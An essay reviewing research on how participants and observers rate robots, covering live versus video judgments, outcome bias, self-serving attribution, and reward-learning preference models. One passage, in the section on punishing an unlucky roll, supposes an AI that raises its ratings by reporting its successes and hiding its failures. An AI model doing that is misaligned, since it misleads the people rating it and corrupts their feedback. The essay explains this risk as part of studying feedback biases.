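Recordings seem to convey bodily experience less well than any other part of an episode, and a few studies have tested how much this loss matters. In *Comparing Human Robot Interaction Scenarios Using Live and Video Based Methods* (2006), Woods, Walters and colleagues had a robot bring a television remote control to 15 seated people from the front, the left and the right. The same people also watched videos of the robot approaching an actor, filmed partly from the actor's point of view.

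People's live and video answers agreed 58% of the time on the approach direction they liked most and 85% of the time on the one they liked least, which was usually the front. Much of that agreement would occur even between different people. Nearly everyone disliked the frontal approach, so pairing one person's live answer with a random person's video answer would give about 74% agreement on the least-liked direction, and about 44% on the most-liked. Live and video answers about whether the robot had stopped too close or too far away agreed between 60% and 80% of the time, depending on the direction.

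A big advantage of the design is that each person judged from both positions, so the disagreements can't be due to observers and participants being different people with different tastes. Either the video left something out, or people were unsure and changed their minds. Uncertainty probably explains much of the disagreement, because most of the switches in favourite were between left and right, and few people cared strongly which of those the robot chose. However, half the group had already met the robot when they watched the videos, so they knew things an ordinary annotator wouldn't.

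*Methodological Issues in HRI* (2006), a follow-up with 42 people, again found high agreement between live and video trials. In both, people disliked the robot approaching from the front when they were seated or standing against a wall. But Woods and colleagues warned that video would probably be less suitable for richer interactions. They cite research showing that babies happily interact with their mothers over live video but become very distressed when the video is a replay and the mother no longer responds to them. A robot that drives up to a chair on a fixed path barely responds to the person, so it is an easy case for video.

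Handing over an object takes more coordination. In *Human Preferences for Robot Eye Gaze in Human-to-Robot Handovers*, Faibish, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2021) had 72 people hand objects to a robot arm with animated eyes and another 72 watch videos of an actor doing so. Both groups liked it best when the robot looked at the giver's face, then at the hand, then at the face again. Across all conditions, about 74% of observers' choices and 71% of participants' choices favored this pattern over the runner-up. The statistical tests did not establish either that the groups differed or that they were equivalent, but any difference is unlikely to be large.

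That makes sense, since a robot's gaze is easy to see on video. But an earlier study by the same group found a small difference. When the robot was reaching for the object, observers preferred it to look from the face to the hand. Participants liked a steady look at the face almost as much, perhaps because being looked at feels different from watching someone else be looked at.

The gap is much larger when the robot moves the person's body. Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi (2025), in *Integrating Perceptions*, staged a medical evacuation in which a robot carried 31 people, one at a time, along an 11-metre route while 30 bystanders stood beside it. Passengers rated the robot's safety at 4.23 out of 7 and bystanders at 5.46, a difference of about one standard deviation. Passengers also trusted it less (3.20 against 4.19 out of 5) and found it less consistent. They were only slightly less likely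 to say it had completed its task.

Bystanders could not feel the robot jolt or sway, so they had less information than passengers. But passengers also had more to lose if it crashed, and may have demanded a higher standard for that reason. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. The groups also judged different parts of the journey, since the robot was empty when it drove up to the passengers and had somebody on board when it passed the bystanders.

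Nervousness may explain some of the gap between passengers' and bystanders' ratings. Passengers' ratings of safety at particular points in the journey rose from 3.58 to 4.11 out of 5 between their first and second trips in each driving mode, while bystanders' ratings stayed at about 4.3. (Pandey and colleagues conclude that passengers felt less safe with repetition, but they base this on a fitted safety index that moved in the opposite direction from the ratings.) A robot trained only on first rides might therefore learn to drive more cautiously than its regular passengers would like.

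*Safe Spot* (2024), a study of a four-legged robot, provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. People who had previously met the robot in person rated it slightly less safe than people who knew it only from online videos (3.3 against 3.5). The study did not assign people to these groups at random, and both groups kept about the same distance from the robot. One person became less comfortable near the robot after seeing it seem to stumble, something promotional videos tend to leave out.

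### Feeling the foot and watching the walk

Because an untrained bystander is a fairly weak observer, a better test compares the person who feels a device with a professional whose job is to watch people use it. Shepherd and Rouse (2020), in *Comparing preference of ankle–foot stiffness in below-knee amputees and prosthetists*, did this with seven people who had lost a leg below the knee and seven prosthetists, the specialists who fit artificial limbs.

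The users walked on an artificial foot whose ankle stiffness the experimenters changed between walks, without saying in which direction. Several prosthetists watched from the side. After each walk, the user and the prosthetists separately indicated whether they wanted the ankle stiffer or softer. The experimenters estimated each person's preferred stiffness as the point where that person was equally likely to answer "stiffer" or "softer".

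On average, prosthetists preferred an ankle 26% stiffer than users did. The gap ranged from near zero for two users to 40 to 50% for two others. Users were also far more consistent. The answers imply that when the ankle was 10% stiffer than the rater liked, a user would ask for a softer one about 96% of the time, and a prosthetist only about 67% of the time. In the preference model, the users' β was about four times as high.

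Prosthetists clearly lacked information that users had. In an earlier study, *Amputee perception of prosthetic ankle stiffness during locomotion*, eight users could correctly identify a stiffness change of just 7.7% three times out of four. Much of what users feel is force, which is hard to see. Several prosthetists noticed that some users compensated for the changes by working their knee muscles differently, so their walk looked the same even though the effort changed. Users had also practised with the foot for about half an hour, longer than the prosthetists had watched it, which may explain some of the users' consistency.

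Missing information could also bias prosthetists towards stiffness, because the signs of an ankle that is too soft, such as the foot slapping down, seem easier to spot than the signs of one that is too stiff. But Shepherd and Rouse suggest that prosthetists may also have judged excessive softness more harmful and deliberately erred towards stiffness. That would be a difference in what they valued, which a clearer view of the ankle would not remove.

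In a second part of the experiment, each user talked with one prosthetist until they agreed on a setting. The agreed settings didn't move consistently towards either the user's or the prosthetist's preference. They should have moved towards the user's if the prosthetists' only problem was that they couldn't feel the foot, but with so few pairs, a real tendency would have been easy to miss. One prosthetist left the decision largely to the user because the changes were too small to see. One user, who had been very consistent alone, moved well towards the prosthetist's choice, explaining that the prosthetist might know what would be best in the long term.

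That user had a point. A user can feel how the foot is today, but a prosthetist has seen what happened to many other patients. The users' consistency also doesn't prove that they were right, since a person can consistently prefer a setting that is bad for their back. Clites, Shepherd and colleagues (2021) noted in *Understanding patient preference in prosthetic ankle stiffness* that researchers did not yet know whether the stiffness people prefer brings any clinical benefit.

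## Outcome bias in participants and observers

Outcome bias means judging the same decision as better or worse because of how it happened to turn out. Suppose a robot in a pizza kitchen takes a short cut between the cook and the oven. On Monday this saves half a minute, but on Tuesday it ends in a collision because a waiter happens to step backwards. The robot had the same information both times, so a rater who thinks worse of Tuesday's decision shows outcome bias. A prosthetist who has followed many patients has learned from how their cases turned out, but a rater who knows how one episode turned out can easily learn too much from it.

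The experiments mostly don't show more outcome bias in participants than in observers, although one might expect more from the cook, who has to clean up after the collision, than from someone watching a video.

### One operation with two endings

The psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey named outcome bias in 1988. In their first experiment, 20 students rated decisions in 15 medical cases that differed only in who decided and what the outcome was. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated one of these cases with 692 people online. In this case, a 55-year-old patient has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of people who have the operation die from it. Each rater read one of four versions, in which either the patient or the physician chose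 the operation, and it either succeeded or failed.

Raters scored the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average was 1.78 when the operation succeeded and 0.68 when it failed. The gap was 1.10 standard deviations when the physician had decided and 0.77 when the patient had. These raters were all observers with nothing to gain or lose, so detachment doesn't remove the bias.

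Most people in the study by Aiyer and colleagues also thought the outcome should count in judging the decision. Their average answer was above 4 on a scale where 5 meant "definitely yes". Only 44 people said it shouldn't count, and even they gave higher scores after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96). The gap is 0.64 standard deviations, though with so few people the true figure could be from about 0.2 to 1.1.

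The size of the effect probably depends on the case and the design. For the same operation, Baron and Hershey had found gaps of only 0.21 and 0.53. Their students saw both outcomes, and some remembered their earlier rating and repeated it.

### Punishing an unlucky roll

Raters have nothing at stake when they judge hypothetical patients. *Understanding Outcome Bias* (Brownback and Kuhn, 2019) used real money and made the role of luck obvious. One player, the principal, won $6 if a die landed on a winning number. The principal started with one winning number, and a second player, the agent, could buy up to four more at 50 cents each. The principal saw how many the agent had bought, then saw the roll, and could then take up to $4 from the agent, paying 25 cents for each dollar taken.

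The number of winning numbers an agent bought fully showed the agent's effort, so a principal who knew it learned nothing more about the agent from the roll. Principals still punished agents more when they lost the roll. Each extra number an agent bought reduced the punishment by $0.36 on average, and a win reduced it by $0.67, almost as much as buying two more numbers.

Brownback and Kuhn tested whether having money at stake caused this by giving the same decision to 99 online workers who had no share in the prize and paid for punishment out of their own fee. These third parties reduced the punishment by $0.20 for each number bought and by $0.28 for a win, so a win had the same effect as 1.4 bought numbers. The paper describes the bias as identical in the two groups, at 1.4 standard deviations of effort. Judging by its regression figures, the third parties may have been slightly less biased,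 but the estimates are too rough to tell.

The comparison is good evidence that an uninvolved judge can still show outcome bias. It is weaker evidence about participants in a joint task, because the principals had a stake in the roll but had done nothing to influence it, whereas a cook has a stake in the result and some responsibility for it.

Disappointment can't explain the third parties' behaviour, since they lost nothing when the die roll was unlucky. Brownback and Kuhn suspected that luck changes what people believe about the agent. They showed another 100 people one round of an agent's play and paid them for correctly guessing how many numbers that agent bought on average over all 13 rounds. A win raised the guess by 0.16 numbers, about a third as much as seeing the agent buy one more number did. People evidently thought lucky agents worked harder. In a kitchen, an observer with this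 habit who saw one short cut succeed by luck would expect the robot to show good judgment on other nights too.

Knowing the outcome also seems to make people pay less attention to the decision. When principals had to punish before seeing the roll, their punishments responded 58% more strongly to effort, although the difference was just short of statistical significance. Yet when looking at the roll first was free, about 90% of principals looked.

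Agents understood the bias better than the principals judging them did. In a version where agents chose whether the principal saw the roll before punishing, they revealed 85% of wins and 46% of losses, and revealing a win reduced the punishment by about $0.44. An AI trained to raise its ratings could learn the same habit without anyone intending it. For example, it might announce every order that goes out on time and not mention the late ones.

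### Culprits, victims and bystanders

A cook whose order goes out late is partly a victim of the robot's mistakes and partly a culprit. Frisch, Kneer and colleagues (2020) compared these roles in *Do You Feel the Same?*, which reports three experiments with 950 people in total. They expected victims to be the most sensitive to outcomes and culprits the least, because people judging themselves can give weight to their own intentions.

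The first experiment partly supported them. Students imagined welding metal with a partner in a sculpture class, either as the welder or as the partner holding the metal. In one version the partner let go in time, and in the other the partner's hand was burned. Students who imagined being the partner judged the welder more harshly when the hand was burned, by 0.45 points on a five-point scale. Among students who imagined being the welder, judgments of themselves differed by only 0.11 points between the two versions.

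That difference did not appear again in the two larger experiments, which added bystanders. In both, a babysitter leaves a toddler beside a filling bath for five minutes to answer the phone, and the child is either fine or drowns. In the third experiment, with 576 people, the death raised moral condemnation by 0.52 points among people imagining themselves as the babysitter, 0.50 among those imagining themselves as the parent, and 0.60 and 0.54 in two groups of bystanders. About 43% of people gave the same moral judgment whether the child lived or died, so the average combines a strong reaction in some people with none in others.

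Two features of the design weaken the conclusion that roles don't matter. Condemnation was already above 4 out of 5 when the child was unharmed, which left little room for any group to react more strongly than another. Participants also only imagined their roles, and read about a burned hand rather than experiencing the injury.

Roles did affect what people wanted to do next. After the death, people in the parent's role wanted much more to assert themselves towards the babysitter and much less to be warm or cooperative. Bystanders who imagined dealing with the babysitter changed in the same direction, but less. If people react to robots similarly, a cook and an observer might give the robot equally low ratings after a collision, but the cook might also start taking tasks away from it. A program that uses the cook's actions as implicit feedback would then pick up more outcome bias than one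 that uses only the cook's ratings.

### Apps, robots and algorithms

Outcomes also affect how people feel after working with a machine. In *Do We Blame it on the Machine?* (2022), Jia, Wu and Sundar sent 31 students on a treasure hunt with a smartphone navigation app, which they introduced as an intelligent teammate. Afterwards, each student received a randomly assigned ranking of either first or 68th out of 74 players. Students told they had won rated their satisfaction at 5.95 out of 7, and those told they had lost rated it at 4.31.

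The experiment is small, and the effect on satisfaction only just reached significance. The question was also about the students' feelings after the game, not the app, and it's reasonable to be less happy after losing. The ranking had no significant overall effect on how far students attributed the result to the app or to themselves. But many products collect feedback through a general question about satisfaction at the end, and treating the students' answers as ratings of the app would have shown a large difference between two identical apps.

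Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024), in *The Journey or the Destination*, studied outcome bias with a robot. Their 82 participants followed a four-legged robot through a virtual military mission to collect supplies dropped by helicopter. In a training run, the robot crossed a river by a bridge. In the real mission, it left the planned route and headed for a riverbed that seemed to have dried up. Half the participants then received a message that the team had crossed and arrived two minutes early. The other half received a message that quicksand had blocked the way and the mission had failed.

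Before the message, the two groups' trust in the robot did not differ significantly. After it, trust was 1.6 points higher on a seven-point scale among those who had succeeded than among those who had failed. The robot had told some participants that it was changing route because the river had dried up. This explanation kept trust from falling when the robot left the route, but it did not reduce the difference in trust between the two groups.

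Outcome bias explains only part of the gap. The message also revealed whether the robot had judged the riverbed correctly, and a robot that mistakes quicksand for dry ground deserves less trust.

In both of these experiments the machine itself did the work. Ismagilova and Ploner (2025), in *Ain't blaming you*, studied people who hand a decision on to one. A principal entrusted a risky investment to an agent, who could decide alone or use an algorithm, and the principal then rewarded or penalised the agent. Outcomes swayed principals in both cases, so involving an algorithm did not make them look at the decision instead of the result. (The division of blame may still change, since *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) found that people judged a delegator less harshly after a failure by a machine than after a failure by a person.)

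None of these experiments randomised the result of joint work with a robot and then compared the person who took part with someone who watched. The best guess from the evidence about people is that both would show outcome bias to a similar degree.

### When luck is noise and when it is bias

How much harm this does to a learned reward depends on where the luck falls. The Bradley-Terry rule needs one more term to show this:

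logit P(A preferred) = β(Q_A − Q_B) + λ(O_A − O_B)

The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds that the rater prefers A. Q is the quality of each decision given what the robot could have known, and O is 1 if the episode succeeded and 0 if it failed. The weight λ measures how much the rater cares about the outcome beyond the decision. (It is unrelated to the training penalty that shares the letter.) When λ is 0, the formula is the ordinary Bradley-Terry rule.

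Suppose β and λ are both 1, and robot A makes better decisions than robot B by 0.5.

| What happened | Chance that the rater prefers A |
|---|---|
| Only A succeeded | 82% |
| Both succeeded or both failed | 62% |
| Only B succeeded | 38% |

If luck affects both robots equally, its effect on the ratings mostly cancels out. Suppose each robot succeeds half the time, however good its decisions are. Averaged over all combinations of outcomes, raters prefer A 61% of the time, and a program that ignores outcomes estimates the gap between the robots as 0.45 instead of 0.5. A still ranks higher because outcome bias has only added noise.

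If better decisions also lead to more successes, the bias exaggerates a real difference. If A succeeds 70% of the time and B 50%, the fitted gap grows to 0.64. The ranking is right, but A's advantage counts twice, once for its quality and once for its results.

The serious problem arises when something other than the robots' decisions makes one robot succeed more often. Suppose a restaurant chain tries out A in kitchens staffed by trainees, where 30% of orders go out on time, and B in kitchens with experienced cooks, where 90% do. Raters now prefer A only 47% of the time, and the fitted gap is −0.10, so the program scores B higher even though A is the better robot. Suppose the program then trains a new robot that starts out using each robot's way of working half the time, with the weak penalty of 0.1 from the earlier examples. The new robot will use A's way 26% of the time, compared with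 more than 99% without outcome bias.

People do make this mistake about each other. Brownback and Kuhn cite an experiment in which researchers randomly gave some group leaders harder tasks, and group members blamed the worse results on poor leadership.

Participants may have an advantage over observers in avoiding outcome bias. A cook who compares two robots has worked with both, so the cook's skill is roughly the same in both cases. An observer who compares recordings from different kitchens may not know that one robot was paired with trainees. The cook loses this advantage if they were new when the first robot arrived and experienced by the time the second did.

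### When an outcome is evidence

Raters are sometimes right to take outcomes into account. Brownback and Kuhn designed their game so that raters could learn nothing about the agent from the roll, but they note that when nobody can see how hard a worker tried, a failed project is a reason to think the worker didn't try hard.

For example, suppose an observer compares two robots on video but can't see whether either one read the order ticket before going to the fridge. Half of robots read the ticket, and they fetch the right ingredient 80% of the time if they read it and 50% of the time if they don't. The chance that a robot read the ticket is then 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), or 62%, after a correct fetch and 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or 29%, after a wrong one, so the observer has good reason to prefer the robot that succeeded. The same preference would be outcome bias if the video clearly showed both robots reading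 the ticket.

A sensible rater gives less weight to outcomes the more of the decision they saw. The cook can learn something about the robot from a puddle of tomatoes in the fridge at closing time, but someone who watched the fridge camera all evening learns nothing more from it. If the cook's ratings follow outcomes more closely than an observer's, a designer can't conclude from this alone that the cook is more biased.

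An outcome can also be evidence about the risk. Frisch and colleagues describe the argument that if harm has just happened, it was probably more likely than it seemed, so the person was negligent in not foreseeing it. This reasoning works when the risk was unknown, but not for Aiyer and colleagues' operation, where raters already knew that 8% of patients die.

Many outcomes are better evidence than one, because luck averages out. A robot that delivers 95 out of 100 orders on time is very likely better than one that delivers 80, if both had similar cooks and orders.

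### Scoring a failed attempt

The formula treats every failure alike, but people don't. Georgiou, Wang and colleagues, in *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies* (2025), had 36 people score a robot from 1 to 10 as it played Set, a card game. The player has to find three cards, out of twelve on the table, that are either all the same or all different on each of four features (number, shape, colour and fill). Each person tried to solve the board, saw the solution, and then scored the robot's attempts at it.

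Correct answers earned an average of 9.87. Wrong answers averaged 4.20, but their scores varied widely, and everyone gave some failures more credit than others. People disagreed about what makes a failure a near miss. If the robot picks two of the three correct cards but the third breaks the rules on every feature, it is close to the solution on that board but shows little grasp of the rules. A robot that picks three wrong cards that follow the rules on three of the four features shows a better grasp of the rules, though it has found none of the solution. Nine people gave credit only for correct cards, seven only for following the rules, and 20 for both.

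Georgiou and colleagues then fitted a scoring rule to each person's ratings, used it to score 10 million simulated boards, and trained a separate model on each set of scores. The best model solved every new board in the test and the worst solved 3%, although all the raters wanted the robot to learn the same game and scored it consistently. Raters' familiarity with machine learning or with Set made no significant difference to how well the models trained on their rules performed.

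People's scores for the robot were also unrelated to how hard they had found the board themselves, so those who had failed to solve it were no more lenient. This is slightly reassuring about participants, but the person and the robot took turns at the same puzzle, and neither one's mistakes could spoil the other's result.

In the pizza kitchen, one rater might give partial credit for bringing the wrong cheese because it's close to the right ingredient, while another might give it for checking the ticket and then finding the shelf empty. Pooling their scores for failed attempts would mix two different ideas of progress.

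### Return and regret

Whether a rater should care about luck depends on the program's assumption about what the ratings measure. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues compare three such assumptions in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026). All three apply the same choice rule to a total for each clip, but they differ in what the total includes.

The usual choice is the clip's return, the sum of the rewards collected during it. A second is regret, which for each action is the value of the best action available minus the value of the action taken. Both values are averages over everything that could happen next. A clip's regret is the sum of the regrets of its actions, and raters prefer the clip with less regret. The third is the change in expected return, which is the rewards collected in the clip, plus the value of the situation at its end, minus the value at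 its start.

Suppose the robot can carry ingredients across the kitchen one tub at a time, which is worth 1, or in a stack. The stack is worth 3 if it arrives, but one time in ten the robot drops it, which is worth −7. Carrying the stack is worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 7 = 2 on average, so it is the better decision.

| Clip | Return | Regret | Change in expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot carries the stack and drops it | −7 | 0 | −7 − 2 = −9 |
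| Robot delivers one tub | 1 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| Robot loads the stack, and the clip ends before it sets off | 0 | 0 | 0 + 2 − 2 = 0 |

A rater who judges by return prefers the single tub. One who judges by the change in expected return prefers the loaded stack, because something good is about to happen. One who judges by regret rates the loaded stack and the dropped stack equally, because the robot made the right decision in both and was unlucky in one.

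Outcome bias is a mistake under the regret model, because regret doesn't depend on luck. Under the return model, the rater is supposed to count the dropped tubs. Reinforcement learning can account for luck later by averaging the rewards over many attempts at the behaviour. This works only if the learned reward applies to outcomes, such as tubs on the floor, and not to the decision to carry a stack.

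Treating choices based on returns as judgements of decisions can favour gambles that usually pay off. If the return from a drop were much worse, at −27, carrying the stack would be worth 0 on average and the single tub would become the better choice. A rater who compares returns, with β = 1, would still prefer a successful stack to a single tub 88% of the time, and nine in ten stacks succeed, so stacks would win about 79% of all comparisons. A program that treats these choices as judgements of the decisions would conclude that carrying stacks is better, because each drop counts as at most one lost comparison, however bad it is.

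A designer can try to choose a model that fits people or try to get people to judge as the model assumes. The same group showed that regret fits people's choices better than return does, but in tasks that involved no luck. Without luck, regret and the change in expected return always give the same ranking, so the finding shows that people look beyond the rewards collected in a clip but not that they make allowances for bad luck.

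Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested ways to make raters' choices follow a chosen model of preference. People learned the rules of a simple game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move and gains one for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. They then chose between pairs of short clips. People who saw each clip's return or regret displayed next to it made choices more in line with that measure. Each group had about 40 people. This shows that raters can be influenced, but a designer can't use this method in practice because calculating return or regret requires the reward that the program is trying to learn.

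Teaching people to calculate return or regret also worked when they rated the same game, with ten people per group. Only the training in return carried over to a different game. The researchers suspect that calculating regret and then learning a new game tired people, who reported more trouble concentrating. Untrained people were also already fairly close to the regret model, which left less room for improvement.

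The easiest method was to replace the question "Which path do you prefer?" Some raters were instead asked which path had better immediate outcomes, and others which path reflected better decision-making. With nine people per group, the question about outcomes produced a small but statistically significant shift in choices towards return, while the question about decisions had no significant effect.

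The test most relevant to outcome bias was the only one that involved luck. The researchers added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random exit, so a sensible choice could end badly and a foolish one could end well. Asking which path reflected better decision-making again failed to move choices significantly towards regret. Asking which path people would prefer to start with did move them significantly in that direction, although the researchers had written that question to encourage the change-in-expected-return model. With ten people per group, the test could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, the result suggests that asking raters to judge the decision isn't enough to make them do it, as do the answers of the 44 people who said that the outcome of an operation shouldn't count and then counted it.

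## Credit and blame between the person and the AI

A rater who counts the outcome also has to decide who was responsible for it. With the late pizza, an observer has no stake in how the ten-minute delay is divided between the robot's mushrooms and the cook's pepperoni. The cook does, because every minute that isn't the robot's fault is probably the cook's.

Self-serving attribution means taking credit for success while blaming failure on other people or circumstances. A cook who does this will give a robot lower ratings for some of the cook's own mistakes, and a program that learns from those ratings has no way to separate the cook's mistakes from the robot's. Very good evidence shows that people explain their own lives this way. It is much less clear that they do so with machines they work with, and in several experiments people blamed themselves rather than the machine.

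### Self-serving attribution and the actor-observer asymmetry

In 1971 Edward Jones and Richard Nisbett proposed a more general difference between participants and observers, which is that people explain their own behaviour by the situation and other people's behaviour by their character. This actor-observer asymmetry is supposed to apply to both successes and failures. For example, a cook who puts pepperoni on the wrong pizza says the ticket was smudged, while someone watching thinks the cook is careless. If the same cook then makes forty perfect pizzas, the asymmetry implies that the cook will credit the dough, while the observer will credit the cook. Self-serving attribution would also lead the cook to blame the ticket for the mistake, but to take credit for the forty pizzas.

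Textbooks included the actor-observer asymmetry for decades, but a meta-analysis found that the average effect was zero after a correction for possible publication bias. Researchers had kept citing a few favourable results and overlooked many that found no effect or the reverse. The predicted asymmetry did appear for negative events, but the opposite appeared for positive ones, which is roughly what self-serving attribution would produce.

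Self-serving attribution itself has held up much better. In *Is There a Universal Positivity Bias in Attributions?*, Mezulis, Abramson and colleagues (2004) pooled 266 studies and found that people attributed good events to themselves more than bad ones, by an average of 0.96 standard deviations. The bias was 1.05 in American samples but only 0.30 in Asian ones, and it was smallest, at 0.21, in people with depression. A designer who collects ratings in several countries may therefore get different amounts of bias from each.

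The self-serving bias looks smaller in joint work. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of self-serving attribution biases* (Allen, Robson and colleagues, 2019) covered 69 studies of athletes explaining real sporting results. The bias was 0.62 standard deviations when athletes explained personal results and 0.28 when they judged their own part in a team's result, though the second estimate rests on only four effect sizes. Athletes also showed a bias of 0.63 in favor of their team, crediting it for wins and blamed outside factors for losses. So a cook who thinks of the robot as a teammate might blame the oven or the customer for a bad result, and excuse both themselves and the robot.

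### Two shares that must add up to one

It's usually hard to prove that someone has claimed too much credit, because nobody knows the right amount. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a foraging game to compare pairs of language models with 764 people who had played it in an earlier study. Each player picked one of nine locations, where the more rewarding ones carried a higher risk of attack by a predator. The pair then foraged at the midpoint of their two choices and shared the gain or loss equally. After each round, both players used a scale from 0 to 1 to divide the credit for a harvest or the blame for a capture between themselves and their partner.

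On average, people gave themselves a 0.081 higher share of the credit than of the blame. This must be a bias, because although a particular player may have deserved more credit than blame, players as a whole can't have. The two partners' true shares added up to 1 in every round, so the average true share was one half after both harvests and captures.

However, players who had chosen a riskier location than their partner took more responsibility, which is reasonable because they had pulled the pair towards it. This link was about one and a half times as strong after a capture as after a harvest, so cautious players were especially ready to blame a bolder partner for failures. If people treat an AI the same way, one that is bolder than its user will get more than its share of the blame for failures, but Okada and colleagues did not test pairs of a person and an AI. The language models, all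 copies of the now outdated Llama 3.3 70B, showed a bias of 0.031, less than half that of the human players.

A comparison of success with failure is essential in this kind of research, because some people take charge of everything. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* uses an index that allows for this. Students rate from 1 to 7 how far a result came from their ability, their effort, the AI's advice and the difficulty of the task. Averaging ability and effort gives an "own" score, and averaging the other two gives an "outside" score:

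bias = ½ × [(own − outside, when right) + (outside − own, when wrong)]

A cook who answers 6 for "own" and 3 for "outside" after both successes and failures has a bias of ½ × (3 − 3) = 0. One who gives the same answers after a success but answers 4 for "own" and 5 for "outside" after a failure has a bias of ½ × (3 + 1) = 2. The index has a weakness for reward learning because it counts both the AI and the difficulty of the task as "outside" causes. A cook who blames a huge order gets the same score as one who blames the robot, but only the second will give the robot a bad rating.

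Working with others doesn't seem to make the bias worse. In *Shared responsibility decreases the sense of agency in the human brain*, 40 people rated their own responsibility higher after good outcomes than after bad ones, and the difference was similar whether they decided alone, in a pair or in a group. When they had no free choice, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant. A cook who only carries out the robot's plan might therefore show less of this bias than one who makes the decisions.

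### Robots that get the blame

The classic demonstration with a robot is *When the robot criticizes you... Self-serving bias in human-robot interaction* (You, Nie and colleagues, 2011). A hidden person controlled a robot that taught 63 people a physical movement. When they tried to reproduce it, the robot gave each of them a randomly assigned good, neutral or bad evaluation. People who got a good evaluation claimed the credit, while those who got a bad one tended to dismiss the criticism, blame the robot and dislike it.

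This is less like the cook's position than it may seem, because the robot was a teacher and a judge. Its negative evaluation had nothing to do with how people had moved, so some of them were presumably right to dismiss it. The experiment shows that people defend themselves against a robot that criticises them, which would matter if a robot told a cook to stop dropping pepperoni.

*Claim success, but blame the bot?* (Mozafari, Schwede and colleagues, 2022) describes an online experiment in which a humanoid service robot either served people successfully, failed, or failed and then recovered with human help. People took more credit for successes than blame for failures, whether the robot's design suggested warmth or competence.

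*Users taking the blame?* (Meyer, Schwede and colleagues, 2023) reports two further experiments by the same group, on a robot that gave a medical diagnosis and one that recommended a medical product. Users again took less responsibility for a failure than for a success, but they shifted the blame to the firm, not the robot. They took more responsibility if a human employee stepped in and solved the problem. They also took more when the robot had a warm design, an effect the earlier experiment had not found.

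So a person can avoid blaming themselves without rating the robot lower. Whom they blame depends on who else is involved, which in a restaurant could include the owner, the supplier or the company that made the robot. A cook with several AI advisers would have even more parties to blame. Meyer and colleagues also mention a study by Jörling and colleagues in which users of service robots took more responsibility for bad outcomes than for good ones, the opposite of self-serving attribution.

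People can show this bias even when they work alone and have little time to think. In *Blaming luck, claiming skill*, people made movements that could go wrong through their own error or through something outside their control. They could generally tell which had happened, yet they still leaned towards blaming the environment for mistakes and crediting themselves for successes. Feedback that a cook gives within seconds by pressing a button may therefore be no less biased than a rating given at closing time.

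### When the robot probably did it

People can have good reason to blame the robot, even when doing so favors them. Suppose a cook makes a mistake on one order in ten and a robot, independently, on three in ten, and an order is late whenever either does. Then 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 37% of orders are late. The robot made a mistake on 0.30/0.37, or 81%, of the late orders and the cook on 0.10/0.37, or 27%, which add up to more than 100% because sometimes both did. A cook who can't see what went wrong should therefore think the robot three times as likely as the cook to have made a mistake.

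If the cook is wrong about the robot and it errs on only one order in ten, each of them made a mistake in 53% of the late orders. The cook reasoned correctly from a false estimate. Alonso, Martinez-Bravo and colleagues make this point about voters. In their survey, people who were happy with public healthcare credited the level of government that their own party ran, and unhappy people blamed the level run by the party they disliked. A rational person with the same starting beliefs, who was unsure which level was responsible, would answer the same way, so these answers need not come from partisan bias, even though they look like it.

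Wounded pride and an honest underestimate of the robot make the cook's ratings wrong in the same direction, so the motive makes little difference to what a reward-learning program learns. It matters a lot to a designer who wants better ratings, because showing the cook a log of the robot's past errors could correct an honest mistake but might do nothing about pride.

### Robots that people excuse

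Some of the best evidence that people don't simply blame machines by habit comes from the desert survival problem, a group exercise about how to survive after being stranded. Two people of the same gender worked on it with a robot. Each group did two tasks, and the experimenters fixed the results so that one succeeded and one failed. People then divided credit and blame among the robot, the other person and themselves.

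Participants gave the robot more credit and less blame than they gave themselves, the reverse of self-serving attribution. They also blamed the other person less than themselves. The robot got about as much credit as the other person but more blame, so people weren't treating it quite like a human colleague. Politeness could explain part of this, because claiming credit in front of a group looks bad, but if people are polite towards a robot, that would still affect the ratings they give it.

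A robot's rank can also affect how people assign credit and blame. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* discusses an earlier experiment in which people did a joint task with the humanoid robot Nao. They took more responsibility for success than they gave the robot, whether it was their subordinate, peer or supervisor. They also took more responsibility for failure, except when the robot was their supervisor, in which case they gave it more. Where people took the larger share of both, they may simply have thought they had done most of the work.

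A robot in a kitchen is usually the cook's subordinate, and research on people suggests that this would make the cook more likely to blame it. In *Power increases the self-serving bias* (Lammers and Burgmer, 2018), people with power over others were more self-serving about collective successes and failures. Feeling a lack of control limited this effect, apparently because blaming outside forces would have made people feel even less in control. Nobody seems to have tested whether being in charge of a robot gives people the same sense of power.

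Economists have tested the bias with money and with beliefs that can be right or wrong. Coutts, Gerhards and Murad (2024), in *What to Blame?*, gave people feedback that combined their own ability with a teammate's and measured how their beliefs about both changed. According to King's College London's *How we distort our beliefs about others for convenience* (2024), 426 students took a quiz and learned how their team had done. With a human partner, they gave more weight to good news than to bad, but with a "virtual robot" they weighed the two about equally and ended up with more accurate beliefs.

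The journal article describes what replaced the teammate as a "random fundamental", so the robot was closer to a random number than to a machine that had taken the quiz. People have little reason to distort their view of a random number, so the result doesn't show that they judge robots fairly. In a separate experiment, Coutts and colleagues found that beliefs were more distorted when outcomes came from human actions. A chatbot or a robot arm that visibly does things lies somewhere between a person and a random number, and the experiment doesn't show where. The result still makes it harder to explain the bias as purely rational updating, which shouldn't depend on whether the other half of the score came from a person.

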